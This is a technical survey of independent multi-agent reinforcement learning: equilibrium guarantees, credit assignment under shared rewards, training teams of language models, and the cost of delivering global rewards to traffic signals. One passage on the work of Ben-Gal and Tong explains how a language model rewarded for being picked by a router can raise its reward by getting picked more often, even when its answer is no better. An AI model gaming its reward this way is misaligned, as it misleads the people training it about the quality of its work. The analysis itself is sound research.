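vᵢ(s) ← vᵢ(s) + η[Σ πᵢ(a|s)qᵢ(s,a) − vᵢ(s)]

Here πᵢ(a|s) is the probability that the player takes action a under a rule such as Boltzmann exploration. Both learning rates fall over time, but η falls faster. For example, after 1,000 visits to a state, α could be 1,000^(−0.6), or about 0.016, and η could be 0.001, so α would be about 16 times η. After a million visits, α would be about 250 times η.

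When η is much smaller than α, the state values hardly change while the players adjust their actions, so each state resembles a simple game repeated with nearly fixed payoffs. Dividing α by the probability of the action makes updates larger for actions the player takes less often. The values of all actions therefore adjust at the same average speed, unlike in the pricing algorithms.

Ozdaglar and colleagues report that the players' average strategies come close to a Nash equilibrium, with an error proportional to the temperature. This result requires that the values stay bounded and that the players keep visiting every state. If the temperature falls slowly enough toward zero, the players can reach an exact equilibrium. They don't have to observe each other's actions or know that they have an opponent.

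The proof doesn't extend to stochastic games in general, because it relies on the players having opposed rewards. For repeated games with a single state, a similar result also covers two players with identical rewards. It guarantees that they approach an equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one.

### Potential games and independent states

Other recent results cover potential games, where agents can have different rewards. In these games, a single function changes by the same amount as an agent's expected return whenever that agent alone changes its policy. An agent that improves its own return in this way therefore also increases the function. A game with identical rewards is the simplest case, since the common return can serve as the function.

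Researchers have proved that agents in such games converge to a Nash equilibrium under several methods, most of which adjust policies directly instead of using Q-learning. In 2025, Guo and colleagues extended the theory to games that have a potential only approximately, but they assumed that agents know their exact Q-values. Etesami (2026) reports in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* that this assumption is no longer necessary. An earlier 2026 paper by Etesami gives a method for such games that learns from one sample per step, without pausing to estimate values. Its guarantee limits the Nash regret, which measures how much an agent could still have gained, on average over training, by changing only its own policy.

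Etesami's newer paper assumes that each agent has its own local state, which depends only on that agent's actions, and requires no potential. The rewards may depend on all agents' states and actions. Wireless devices fit this setting if each controls its own battery and queue but their signals interfere. An agent observes only its own state, actions and reward, and updates its policy at every step, without phases or messages from other agents.

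Etesami proved that each agent's average regret, the difference between the reward it received and what it could have received with the best fixed policy, falls roughly in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. Halving the regret therefore takes about four times as many steps. The time needed depends on the sizes of the local state spaces, not on the number of their combinations. The result guarantees an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over joint behavior in which no agent could gain by committing in advance to a different policy. This condition is weaker than a Nash equilibrium because the agents' choices may be correlated. Under an additional stability condition, the agents converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

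V-learning, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2021, reaches an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in general stochastic games with a fixed number of steps per episode. According to Jiang and colleagues, the number of episodes it needs grows with the largest number of actions any one agent has, not with the number of joint actions. The agents learn independently, but after training they need a shared source of random numbers to coordinate their final policies.

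| Method | Games covered | What researchers have proved | Reward required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Q-learning | Deterministic teams | Best joint policy | Identical |
| Hysteretic and lenient learning | None | No convergence guarantee | Identical |
| Importance weights and fingerprints | None | No convergence guarantee | Any |
| I2Q | Deterministic teams with one best joint policy | Best joint policy | Identical |
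| Best Possible Q-Learning | Teams, including random ones, if agents can sample all possible transition probabilities | Best joint policy | Identical |
| Alternating updates (MA2QL) | Teams | A Nash equilibrium | Identical |
| Frozen phases with inertia | Weakly acyclic games | A Nash equilibrium, with high probability | Each agent's own |
| Frozen phases with memory of past results | Common interest games | Best joint policy, with high probability | Each agent's own, if all agree on the best joint policies |
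| Two learning speeds | Two-player zero-sum games | An approximate Nash equilibrium | Opposed |
| Policy-gradient method (Etesami, 2026) | Approximate potential games | Low average Nash regret | Each agent's own |
| Online method for independent local states (Etesami, 2026) | Games with independent local states | An approximate coarse correlated equilibrium; Nash under a stability condition | Each agent's own |
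| V-learning | General games with fixed-length episodes | An approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, using shared random numbers | Each agent's own |

A team here is a game in which all agents receive identical rewards. Most of the guarantees also assume that every agent sees the full state. The method for independent local states requires agents to see less, and Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) relaxed the assumption further by studying potential games in which agents only partly observe their independent local states. Their agents learn an approximate Nash equilibrium without communicating, but the time and data required grow somewhat faster than any polynomial.

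### What independent learners cannot achieve in general

In games with a single state, agents can learn independently and efficiently so that each one's average regret approaches zero. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, proved that this is impossible in general once there are changing states. They established three results:

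- With two players whose policies depend only on the current state, no algorithm that runs in polynomial time can guarantee every player vanishing average regret.
- With three players, the same holds even if their policies may depend on history.
- If the game is unknown in advance, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of players, however much computing power is available.

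The first two results assume, as is widely believed, that certain problems related to finding Nash equilibria have no efficient algorithm. The third doesn't need this assumption. All three apply even to a central algorithm that controls every player, as long as the players randomize independently in each episode, so the difficulty doesn't come only from the players' lack of information about one another.

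The theorems concern the worst case among games with arbitrary rewards and measure regret against all possible policies, including those with memory. They are compatible with a 2022 result by Erez and colleagues, who showed that independent learners can achieve vanishing regret if the comparison is limited to policies that depend only on the current state. They also allow V-learning to find a coarse correlated equilibrium, because it has no guarantee about regret during training and uses shared random numbers at the end. Foster and colleagues conclude that the policies its agents follow while learning do not have vanishing regret in general.

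The results also don't rule out convergence without a time limit, or efficient learning in games with special structure, such as two-player zero-sum games and potential games. Games with identical rewards also have special structure. If a team follows its best joint policy in every episode, no agent has any regret, because none could have raised the common reward by acting differently.

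## How a shared global reward weakens each agent's learning signal

A global reward gives every agent the same objective as the whole system, so no agent can increase its reward by making the system perform worse. With a local reward, a traffic signal can do this by sending its queue into a street that is already full.

In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer (2001) call a reward "factored" if an agent can improve it only by improving the system's objective. A global reward always meets this condition because it is the system's objective. But they criticize it because, in a large system, so many agents affect the reward that each one can hardly detect the effect of its own actions.

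### Noise from the other agents

Suppose n agents each choose between a right and a wrong action, and the global reward is the share of agents that chose correctly. One agent's choice changes the reward by 1/n. If the other agents choose at random, their combined contribution has a standard deviation of √(n − 1)/(2n), or about 1/(2√n). This noise is about √n/2 times as large as the effect of the agent's own choice, and the ratio grows with n.

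An independent learner compares the average rewards of its two actions. If it tries each action in half of m trials, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 1/√(mn). When m = 4n, the effect of its choice on the reward is twice this standard error, and the agent identifies the right action about 98% of the time.

| Agents | Effect of one agent's choice | Noise from the others | Trials needed |
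|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 64 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 1,600 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0016 | 400,000 |

All agents can learn from the same trials, so these are totals for the whole group. With a local reward of 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one, two trials would be enough for any number of agents.

Rescaling the reward doesn't help, because it changes the effect and the noise by the same factor. Exploring less doesn't help either. If every agent takes its preferred action 95% of the time, the others' behavior becomes more predictable, but each agent also tries its alternative less often. In this example the two changes cancel exactly, and the agents still need about 4n trials.

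When 400 agents choose at random and the learning rate stays at 0.1, each agent's Q-values keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.006, more than twice the true difference in value between the two actions.

Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, measured the noise in agents' learning signal in a game where they assign demand to shared resources and all receive the same penalty for congestion. The agents learned by policy gradient, which estimates how to adjust each agent's action probabilities. The variance of one agent's estimate rose from 8.9 with five agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. This is a 640-fold increase for 300 times as many agents, roughly double what proportional growth would give.

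Yang and Liu also trained agents to assign computing jobs to servers. With two agents, all the methods they compared did about equally well. With ten, independent learners scored −28.7, and agents trained with a central value function did no better, at −29.4. Their own method scored −9.7, although they trained the other two for 2.5 times as many episodes. Yang and Liu's method compares the system with an efficient state calculated from an engineering model and gives each agent feedback on whether its action moved the system toward that state. This requires a suitable model and, during training, measurements of every part of the system that the agent influences.

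### A limit for every learning algorithm

A better algorithm can need fewer than 4n trials, but Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that there is a limit. They used the same kind of game, in which each agent has one right action and the reward is the share of agents that chose correctly. Their argument counts the possible results of learning:

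1. Each trial produces one of n + 1 possible rewards, from 0/n to n/n, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)ᵐ different sequences of rewards.
2. If the algorithm makes no random choices, this sequence determines its final joint policy. It can therefore end with at most (n + 1)ᵐ different joint policies.
3. Suppose a coin flip determines which action is right for each agent. The probability that any given joint policy is right for at least 90% of the agents is then at most e^(−0.32n).
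4. The probability that at least one of the possible final policies is this good is therefore at most (n + 1)ᵐ × e^(−0.32n).

If this last number is below 1/4, there is at least one version of the game in which the algorithm fails to come within 0.05 of the best reward. To avoid this, it needs at least

m ≥ (0.32n + log(1/4)) / log(n + 1)

trials, where log is the natural logarithm. Bagnell and Ng extend the result to algorithms that make random choices.

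For 400 agents, the bound is 22 trials. For 100,000 traffic signals, it is about 2,800, although Bagnell and Ng write more loosely that learning may take "on the order of" 100,000 days, with one trial per day. A simple method can find every right action in 100,001 trials. One signal at a time changes its action while the others keep theirs fixed, so there is no noise. But the signals need a schedule for taking turns, which independent learners don't have.

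The bound applies even to a central algorithm that chooses and observes every action. With 100,000 agents, one reward carries at most about 17 bits of information. Finding the right action for 90% of the agents takes about half a bit per agent, or roughly 50,000 bits.

Local rewards remove this limit. Bagnell and Ng's second result covers systems with changing states, where only a few neighbors directly influence each agent. The learner records every agent's local rewards and state transitions, uses them to estimate a model of the whole system, and then computes a joint policy from the model. The number of trials it needs grows only in proportion to log n.

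The logarithm appears because estimates improve quickly with more data. After c samples, the probability that an estimated average reward is off by more than 0.1 is at most 2e^(−0.02c). To be 95% sure that one such estimate for each of 400 agents is accurate, the learner needs 484 samples per agent. For 100,000 agents it needs 760. (These figures allow for random rewards, so they are not comparable with the bound of 22 trials.)

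This method reduces the number of trials needed but doesn't reduce communication, because the learner pools data from all the agents to fit a single model. The learner also has to know which agents are neighbors, and computing a policy from the model can take a lot of processing. The theorem therefore doesn't show that agents learning separately from local rewards will find the best joint policy.

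Bagnell and Ng also ran an experiment in which each agent's right action gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and its wrong action gave the same reward with probability 0.2. Their global learner used least-squares regression on the global reward and all the agents' actions to estimate each agent's contribution. It still learned more slowly than a learner given the local rewards. An independent learner would have even less information, since it doesn't observe the other agents' actions.

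In a second experiment, agents decided when to reboot computers in a ring, where a failure made neighboring computers more likely to fail. Policy-gradient learners with local rewards needed about the same number of examples at every size tested, up to more than 100 agents. With the global reward, they needed more examples roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

### Filtering out the others' contribution

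An independent learner can try to remove the noise without any extra information. Chang, Ho and Kaelbling (2003), in *All learning is local*, model the global reward at time t as

gₜ = r(s) + bₜ

where r(s) is the agent's own contribution in state s and bₜ is everything else. They assume that bₜ changes by a small random amount at each step. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from a series of measurements, estimates both parts. The agent then uses its estimate of r(s) as the reward in ordinary Q-learning.

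Suppose an agent contributes 0 in one cell of a grid and 20 in another, while the other agents contribute about 50. The agent receives 50 in the first cell and 70 in the second. Because the others' contribution changes slowly, the filter attributes most of the increase to the second cell. Later the others contribute 200, so the agent receives 200 in the first cell and 220 in the second. The difference is still 20, but without a filter the agent would rank the first cell, where it now receives 200, above the second, where it earlier received 70.

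Chang and colleagues placed ten agents on a five-by-five grid. The agents did not get in each other's way, but each received the sum of all ten rewards. With the filter, seven agents found the best policy and three settled on a slightly worse one. Without it, about half found the best policy early on, but their performance dropped sharply when the rest began to find it and the global reward rose. This was probably because recently updated entries in the early learners' Q-tables included the higher reward and older entries did not, so the tables no longer ranked the actions correctly.

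Chang and colleagues also tested the filter on radio nodes that moved to keep a network connected. The nodes saw only their immediate surroundings and received a measure of the whole network's performance. Agents using the filter again did better than ordinary Q-learners.

The filter works best when the others' contribution changes slowly. In the game with right and wrong actions, the other agents choose again in every trial, so the noise in one trial doesn't help predict the noise in the next. A filter can only average it out over many trials, as an ordinary learner does. The model also assumes that the agent's contribution doesn't depend on what the others are doing, so it cannot represent two signals that help traffic only by turning green together.

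### Difference rewards

A difference reward compares the global reward with what it would have been if one agent had acted differently:

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

Here G is the global reward, a is the joint action, a₋ᵢ is the other agents' part of it, and cᵢ is a fixed action that replaces agent i's choice. The subtracted term doesn't depend on agent i's action, so the difference reward and the global reward rank that agent's actions in the same order.

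Suppose nine of 16 agents choose correctly, including agent i, so the global reward is 9/16. If agent i had chosen the wrong action, the reward would have been 8/16. Agent i's difference reward is therefore 1/16 whatever the other 15 agents do, so their choices no longer add noise to its learning signal.

Wolpert and Tumer tested difference rewards in a game where agents choose which nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors adds x × e^(−x/c) to the global reward, so nights that are nearly empty or too crowded both score badly. The table shows two possible choices for an agent that attends one night a week, with c = 6 and cᵢ set to staying at home:

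| Agent's choice | Visitors with and without the agent | Value of the night with and without the agent | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 11 and 10 | 1.76 and 1.89 | −0.13 |
| Monday | 5 and 4 | 2.17 and 2.05 | +0.12 |

The other six nights cancel out in the difference reward, so the agent needs to know only the attendance on its own night, while the global reward requires the attendance on all seven. A difference reward can therefore be computed from less information than the global reward if each action affects only a small part of the system.

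The best-performing difference reward compared the agent's choice with an average one, as if the agent had spread its visit evenly over the week, rather than leaving the agent out. This reduced the noise further, but computing it required the attendance on every night. With the plain global reward, agents did adequately in small groups but much worse as the group grew into the hundreds. The better difference rewards were far less sensitive to group size.

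In many systems, an agent can't calculate the subtracted term. For example, a traffic signal that receives the average speed of a city's traffic can't calculate what that speed would have been if the signal had stayed red. Yang and Liu point out that this calculation requires access to the reward function or a simulator. A traffic simulator would also need the positions of the vehicles and the actions of the other signals.

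### Learning how to divide the reward

If nobody can calculate each agent's contribution, a learning algorithm can estimate it. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, give each agent its own value function Qᵢ(hᵢ,aᵢ), based on its history hᵢ and action aᵢ. They train the sum of these functions to predict the team's rewards, using the error

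r + γ Σ max Qᵢ(hᵢ',a') − Σ Qᵢ(hᵢ,aᵢ)

Both sums run over all agents. The algorithm uses this single error to adjust every agent's network.

In one task, two agents earn the team 3 points for picking up an object and 5 for delivering it. If A picks up an object while B delivers another, both receive 8. Ignoring future rewards, if A's action has a value of 3 and B's has a value of 5, the values sum to the reward, so the error is zero and neither value changes. If A later picks up an object while B is only walking, the reward is 3, the values are 3 and 0, and the error is again zero. An independent learner in A's place would receive 8 the first time and 3 the second for the same action.

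After training, each agent can act alone, because the agents maximize the sum of their values if each maximizes its own. During training, however, the algorithm needs the current values of every agent's chosen action and best next action, which an agent cannot work out from the global reward.

Sunehag and colleagues compared several kinds of learners on seven two-player tasks in which each agent saw only a small area around itself. Value decomposition did much better than both independent learning and a central learner that chose actions for both agents. Because the tasks had only two players, these results provide little evidence of how well the method works with large groups.

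The central learner often left one agent inactive, which the researchers call the lazy agent problem. In their example, two soccer players share a reward for goals, and one has become the better scorer. When the weaker player shoots, the team scores less often, so that player learns to stop shooting and never improves. Value decomposition did not always prevent this. In a version of the pickup task with a single narrow corridor, the problem remained until the agents shared network weights.

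Later methods combine the agents' values in more complicated ways than a sum. QMIX uses a neural network, restricted so that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. *Decentralized Asymmetric DQN* (Bhati, Kadkol and colleagues, 2026) compares independent Q-learning with value-decomposition networks, QMIX and a more flexible method called QPLEX. In simulated battles between mixed units, where the agents had to coordinate their targets, independent learners performed poorly. But when five identical units faced six opponents, or ten faced eleven, independent learners did well and the decomposition methods performed poorly. A shared reward is therefore not always a serious obstacle for teams of this size, especially if each agent can do well by attacking whatever is best for itself.

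An algorithm can also divide the global reward itself among the agents. *Locality Matters* (Zohar, Mannor and Tennenholtz, 2022) introduced LOMAQ, which can learn a local reward function for each agent by fitting the sum of these functions to the observed global reward. It then trains the agents' values on the estimated local rewards. In two tasks with 15 agents, LOMAQ clearly outperformed independent Q-learning and several methods trained on the global reward. It learned almost as fast with estimated local rewards as with real ones. Independent learners with real local rewards also learned quickly but settled on worse policies.

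LOMAQ trains centrally, using the states and actions of all agents and a map of which agents affect each other. Its simplest version also assumes that the agents' contributions can be added together, which can be wrong. In one test, two agents earned a reward of 1 if at least one of them reached a landmark. Each could earn 1 alone, so the learned functions predicted 2 when both were at the landmark.

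Zohar and colleagues corrected this by adding a reward function for the pair. But the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of neighbors. An agent with four neighbors belongs to 16 groups within its neighborhood, including the one where it is alone.

### Teams of language models

Developers face the same problem when they train several language models to work together. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists several methods that give every model the full team reward. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes lazy agents, which contribute little and rely on the others, as a persistent problem.

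Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, measured how the noise in training updates depends on team size. Several copies of a small language model answered the same school mathematics problem, and a router picked one answer for grading. With a shared reward, every model received that grade. Ben-Gal and Tong compared the shared reward with an estimate of how much the expected grade would change without one model's answer. With three models, the noise in the updates for one of the assigned roles was 41% as large under this estimate as under the shared reward. The figure was 15% with six models and 9% with nine.

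Less noise did not help the smallest teams. With three models, accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with the shared reward and by 3.3 to 3.4 points with two contribution signals, and the researchers could not separate the methods statistically. With nine models, the contribution signal did better at the three learning rates in their main test:

| Learning rate | Change in accuracy, shared reward | Change in accuracy, contribution signal | Collapsed models, shared reward | Collapsed models, contribution signal |
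|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 points | +4.6 points | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 points | +4.9 points | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 points | +8.3 points | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

A model counts as collapsed if its final accuracy was more than five points below the untrained model's. The router in this test picked answers at random, so the models did not influence each other and the test isolates the effect of noise.

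Rewarding only the model whose answer the router picked did nearly as well as the contribution signal in this test. Ben-Gal and Tong show that this reward can give the models a misleading signal when the router judges the answers. Suppose the router picks the first of two correct answers 80% of the time. The first model then receives an average reward of 0.8, although the team would do just as well without it. That model can increase its reward by getting the router to pick its answer more often, even if the answer is no better.

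Other methods use Shapley values, which average an agent's contribution over all the orders in which the team could form. For example, *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines a Shapley value with the team's reward. Exact values take a lot of computation because a team of nine has 512 possible subgroups, counting the empty one. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out that even simpler comparisons can take a lot of computation if the models have to generate new answers each time. The same paper questions whether the assumptions behind value decomposition suit language, because a message can help in one context and do harm in another.

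*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) avoids extra grading with a regression much like the one in Bagnell and Ng's experiment. The regression estimates each agent's contribution from the team's rewards and all the agents' actions. The agents act one after another, so the method also credits each agent for its influence on those that follow. In a test with 16 simple agents, the mean squared error of the estimated credit was 30 times lower than with a shared reward.

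When Deshmukh and colleagues trained language models to write Python code, their method reduced regret by 61% relative to training on the shared reward. Regret is the reward lost during training compared with the best possible. Like the simplest version of LOMAQ, the basic method assumes that the shared reward is the sum of the agents' contributions. They therefore added terms for pairs of agents, which let the method assign credit in a game where the reward depends on whether two agents' choices differ.

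## How a global reward is computed and delivered, and what that costs

Difference rewards and value decomposition still need a global reward to start from. On real streets, equipment has to measure the whole system, compute that reward and deliver it to every agent for as long as the agents learn.

### The path of one reward

Suppose 16 traffic signals each choose one of four phases every five seconds. The global reward is minus the total time that vehicles spend waiting at all 16 intersections, and a control center acts as the central aggregator. Each reward then takes the following path:

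1. Each signal measures the waiting time on its own approach roads during the five seconds after its action.
2. It sends this number to the center, along with the number of the step.
3. The center waits until it has all 16 messages.
4. It adds up the waiting times, puts a minus sign in front of the total and sends the result to every signal.
5. Each signal looks up what it observed and did in that step, and updates the matching entry in its Q-table.

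The signals have to measure the same five seconds. If one signal's clock runs a step behind, its waiting time belongs to an earlier joint action, and the error enters the reward of all 16 signals. A faulty detector also affects every reward. If it always reports 100 seconds too many, it lowers each reward by 100 and, with γ = 0.9, eventually lowers every entry in every table by 1,000, but it doesn't change which action has the highest value. Random errors are worse because they add noise to every signal's reward. With local rewards, a faulty detector would affect only its own signal.

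The center can't compute the total until the slowest message arrives. If each message has a 99% chance of arriving on time, all 16 arrive on time in 85% of steps. With 100 signals, that falls to 37%. When a message is missing, the center can request it again, which delays every signal's reward, or skip the step, so that no signal learns from it. If messages fail at random, skipping steps just slows learning. But if they fail mostly when traffic is heavy, the lost rewards are mostly low ones, and actions that cause jams look better than they are.

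When a measurement is missing, adding up only those that have arrived is worse than reusing the last value received. Arguello Calvo and Dusparic, in *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Lights Control*, trained signals at three junctions in a simulator with a reward of 1/W, where W is the total waiting time of the vehicles in the observed network. Suppose vehicles have waited 10, 20 and 70 seconds at the three junctions, so the reward is 1/100, or 0.01. If a real control center lost the third number and summed only the other two, it would compute 1/30, or 0.033, and all three signals would receive more than three times the correct reward. Using the last number received from the third junction would limit the error to whatever had changed there since.

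The calculation takes almost no time, but the center needs the right inputs. The three junctions couldn't each send 1/W for their own roads, because 1/10 + 1/20 + 1/70 is about 0.16, while the reward for the total of 100 is 0.01. The center may also need to know the layout of the network. *Integrating Independent and Centralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Network Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Zha, 2019) presents QCOMBO, a method whose global reward is a weighted sum of local rewards. The weights come from PageRank, an algorithm that ranks the points of a network by how well connected they are. If a city adds an intersection, the weights change, and the values the signals learned under the old weights no longer fit the new reward.

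If a message returning the reward to a traffic signal is lost, that signal misses one update while the others learn as usual. Q-learning tolerates this as long as the signal doesn't record the missing reward as zero, because zero is the best possible score when the reward is minus the waiting time.

Finally, the signal must match the reward to the right action. If a reward arrives 12 seconds after the interval it describes, the signal has already chosen three more actions and may credit the reward to the latest one unless the reward includes its step number. With that number, the signal can still update the correct entry, and the delay only requires a little memory and leaves the table slightly outdated.

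A small example shows how much harm this can do. Suppose action A always earns 1 and action B always earns 0, but each reward arrives one step late and the agent credits it to whatever it is doing at the time:

| How the agent chooses | Average reward credited to A | Average reward credited to B |
|---|---|---|
| At random in every step | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repeats its last action 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.1 |
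| Always alternates | 0 | 1 |

An agent that alternates between actions learns the opposite of the truth. Traffic signals eventually have to alternate between directions, so they are at some risk of this error.

Step numbers don't help if the reward covers a long period. A center can compute total trip time only after the trips have ended. If a trip takes 20 minutes, its duration depends on up to 240 decisions at each signal along the way, and the reward doesn't show which of those decisions mattered.

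If the center fails altogether, all 16 signals stop learning, but they can still change their lights because each has its own table. Under central control, they would have no instructions and would need a backup plan. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, object to central controllers because they can be costly to install, they route all communication through one point, and they make the system more vulnerable to malicious attacks. A central aggregator shares these weaknesses to some extent. An attacker who took it over couldn't switch the lights directly, but could teach every signal a bad policy by changing one number per step.

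### Guo's criticism of systems called independent

In a 2019 thesis at the University of California, Davis, Jin Guo criticized researchers for calling systems independent when they rely on a central unit. He discussed the traffic signals of Arguello Calvo and Dusparic and the Pong players of Tampuu and colleagues. In his view, the central unit still collects data, computes the reward and distributes it, which "does not reduce any communication complexity".

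Under central control, each of the 16 signals sends its observation to the center and receives a phase, which takes 32 messages per step. The center can compute the reward from the observations, so it needs no further messages. When the signals learn independently from a global reward, each sends its waiting time and receives the reward, which also takes 32 messages. The equal counts support Guo.

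The messages differ in size, however. In QCOMBO, a signal's observation contains four numbers for each incoming lane (queue length, number of vehicles, average waiting time and average delay), two for the current phase and one for how long the phase has lasted. With eight incoming lanes, that makes 35 numbers. The table compares three ways of running the 16 signals:

| | Central control | Independent learning, global reward | Independent learning, local rewards |
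|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per step during learning | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Each signal sends | 35 numbers | 1 number | Nothing |
| Each signal receives | 1 phase | 1 number | Nothing |
| Choice in each step | 1 among 4.3 billion joint actions | 16 among 4 phases | 16 among 4 phases |
| Messages per step after learning | 32 | 0 | 0 |

In computer science, communication complexity usually means the number of bits exchanged. If a number takes 32 bits, central control requires about 18,000 bits per step and the global reward about 1,000. The global reward saves bits only in messages to the center. Messages from the center are larger than under central control, because a reward takes 32 bits and a choice among four phases takes 2. In practice, each message also carries an address and other overhead. If this adds 28 bytes per message, a common minimum on the internet, central control requires only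 about three times as many bits as the global reward.

How much data this saves depends on the design. Each signal in Arguello Calvo and Dusparic's system observes two grids of 64 by 64 cells, one for the vehicles' positions and one for their speeds, so sending one number instead of all 8,192 values would save much more. But one number per signal is enough only if the center can compute the reward from such summaries. To compute trip times, the center would have to recognize each car at the start and end of its trip, so the signals would have to report individual vehicles.

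Choosing an action also becomes simpler. With four phases at each of 16 signals, there are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, joint actions. A controller that compared a billion of them per second would need more than four of the five seconds available. Independent signals make 16 choices among four phases, so together they compare 64 values. A central controller can gain the same advantage by splitting the decision, for example by keeping a separate value function for each signal, as value decomposition does.

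Delays also matter less with a global reward than under central control, because a late reward delays only a learning update, while a late control message delays the lights. The signals need rewards only while they are learning, whereas central control needs messages for as long as it operates.

Guo's count is based on an update after every step, but Q-learning can also use stored experience. Each signal could keep its own records, send the center one file of waiting times at the end of the day and receive one file of rewards. This would take 32 messages a day instead of about 553,000, and each file would hold 17,280 numbers, or 69 kilobytes. The signals' policies would then stay fixed during the day, which would also make each signal's environment more stable.

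If the traffic signals can upload their waiting times every night, they can probably also upload their complete observations, about 2.4 megabytes per signal. A central computer could then train all the policies on the combined data and send the policies back before morning. A city that can already collect the data for a global reward therefore needs a reason other than limited communication to train its signals independently, such as privacy or limited central computing power.

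One version of the traffic system requires the signals to share more than the reward. Arguello Calvo and Dusparic added a fingerprint to each signal's observation to help the networks account for the age of their stored experience. Each agent can compute the fingerprint of Foerster and colleagues from the training schedule, but this one contains learning errors and example weights from the other signals, which signals on a street would have to exchange. The version without the fingerprint gave the best results.

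### When the global reward costs little

A simulator can compute the reward and give it to every agent without sending a message. The developer can then install the trained policies in the real system. The QCOMBO paper argues that traffic signals suit this approach because each has only a few possible actions and because better sensors are bringing real measurements closer to simulated ones. In its experiments, policies trained on small road networks also worked on larger ones with different traffic, but all the networks were simulated, so the experiments don't show how well the policies would work on real streets.

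Computing and delivering a global reward also takes little work if every agent can observe the reward for itself. In cooperative Pong, the game software supplied the penalties, but each player could have computed them itself because the screen shows when the ball goes out of play, so Guo's criticism is weak here. Some physical systems have a similar signal. For example, every generator on a power grid can measure the grid's frequency, which falls when demand exceeds supply.

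Agents in the same place can share a reward with little communication. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework Design for Efficient Single-Intersection Traffic Light Control* (Lytvynenko and Rebezyuk) treats one intersection as a team of agents, each of which controls its own group of lights. If one roadside cabinet housed all of these agents, they could share a reward without sending it outside the cabinet.

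Delivering rewards takes fewer messages when the rewards are rare. In cooperative Pong, for example, penalties became rarer as the players improved. Sixteen traffic signals that received a reward every 15 minutes instead of every five seconds would need 1/180 as many messages. But if a center sends a message only when the reward isn't zero, an agent will mistake a lost penalty for a zero unless it confirms each message it receives, so that the center can resend the lost ones.

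Rare rewards also make learning harder, and the remedy may require frequent messages again. *Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing* (Jiang, Ding and Lu, 2024) presents MACE, a method for tasks in which agents seldom receive a reward. At every training step, each agent sends the others a number measuring how unfamiliar its current observation is, and all of them receive an extra reward based on the sum of these numbers. If 16 agents sent the numbers to each other individually, this would take 240 messages per step.

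Agents need the global reward only while they are learning. A city could switch off the aggregator afterwards, but would have to switch it on again to retrain the signals when traffic patterns changed.

### Why learning in the field is different

Arguello Calvo and Dusparic trained their three signals for 1,000 simulated hours, with a decision every second. On a real street, this would take 42 days of continuous operation. At two messages per signal per step, the reward alone would require 21.6 million messages. The share of random actions falls from 100% to 1% during the first 100 hours, so for about four days, real drivers would face signals that often choose their phase at random.

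The benefit would be uncertain. In light traffic, the trained signals earned four to five times the reward of signals on fixed timers. In heavy traffic, the best of them only matched the fixed timers.

Measurement is also harder on a street than in a simulator. The simulator tracks every vehicle's speed and counts how long it has been moving at less than 0.1 meters per second. A wire loop in the road detects a vehicle above it but doesn't measure how long each car in the queue has been standing still. A city would need cameras, radar or data from the cars, or a reward that its existing detectors can measure.

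Faster systems leave less time to deliver the reward. A mobile network may adjust its transmitters every millisecond. If ten devices learned from a global reward at that pace, they would exchange 20,000 messages per second with the aggregator, and each round trip would have to take less than a millisecond for the reward to arrive before the next action.

In a simulation, every reward also arrives immediately, intact and matched to the right action, so the results don't show how well a method would cope with delays and losses. Researchers could add such faults to the simulation.

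A global reward is also harder to compute when agents have different owners. Jiang and Lu say one reason for decentralized learning is that autonomous vehicles or robots may belong to different companies, so they may not be able to observe each other's actions. Yet their method, I2Q, gives all agents the same reward, so the companies would have to agree on a common objective and reveal enough data for someone to compute it.

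In the theoretical version of I2Q, each agent could compute the global reward locally if it knew the formula, because every agent sees the full state and the reward depends only on the state and the next state. But each agent would then have to receive the full state, which usually contains far more data than a single reward.

### What "fully decentralized" means

Researchers use the term "fully decentralized" for arrangements that contradict each other. In their survey of fully decentralized methods, Jiang and colleagues say that agents may not obtain any information from one another during or after training, including actions, experiences and network parameters. But in the most popular setting the survey describes, all agents receive one shared reward.

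Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) call their model of networked agents fully decentralized because each agent acts and receives its reward locally. The rewards stay private, but agents exchange messages with their neighbors. All agents also observe the global state and everyone's actions.

Each model violates an assumption of the other. The survey excludes networked agents because they share information, and agents with a shared reward don't receive it locally in the sense of the 2018 paper. That paper also notes that identical rewards greatly simplify the problem because each agent can then estimate the common value without exchanging information, though this applies only once the agents have received the reward.

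| | Agents with a shared reward | Networked agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The same for all | Private |
| Other agents' actions | Hidden | Visible to all |
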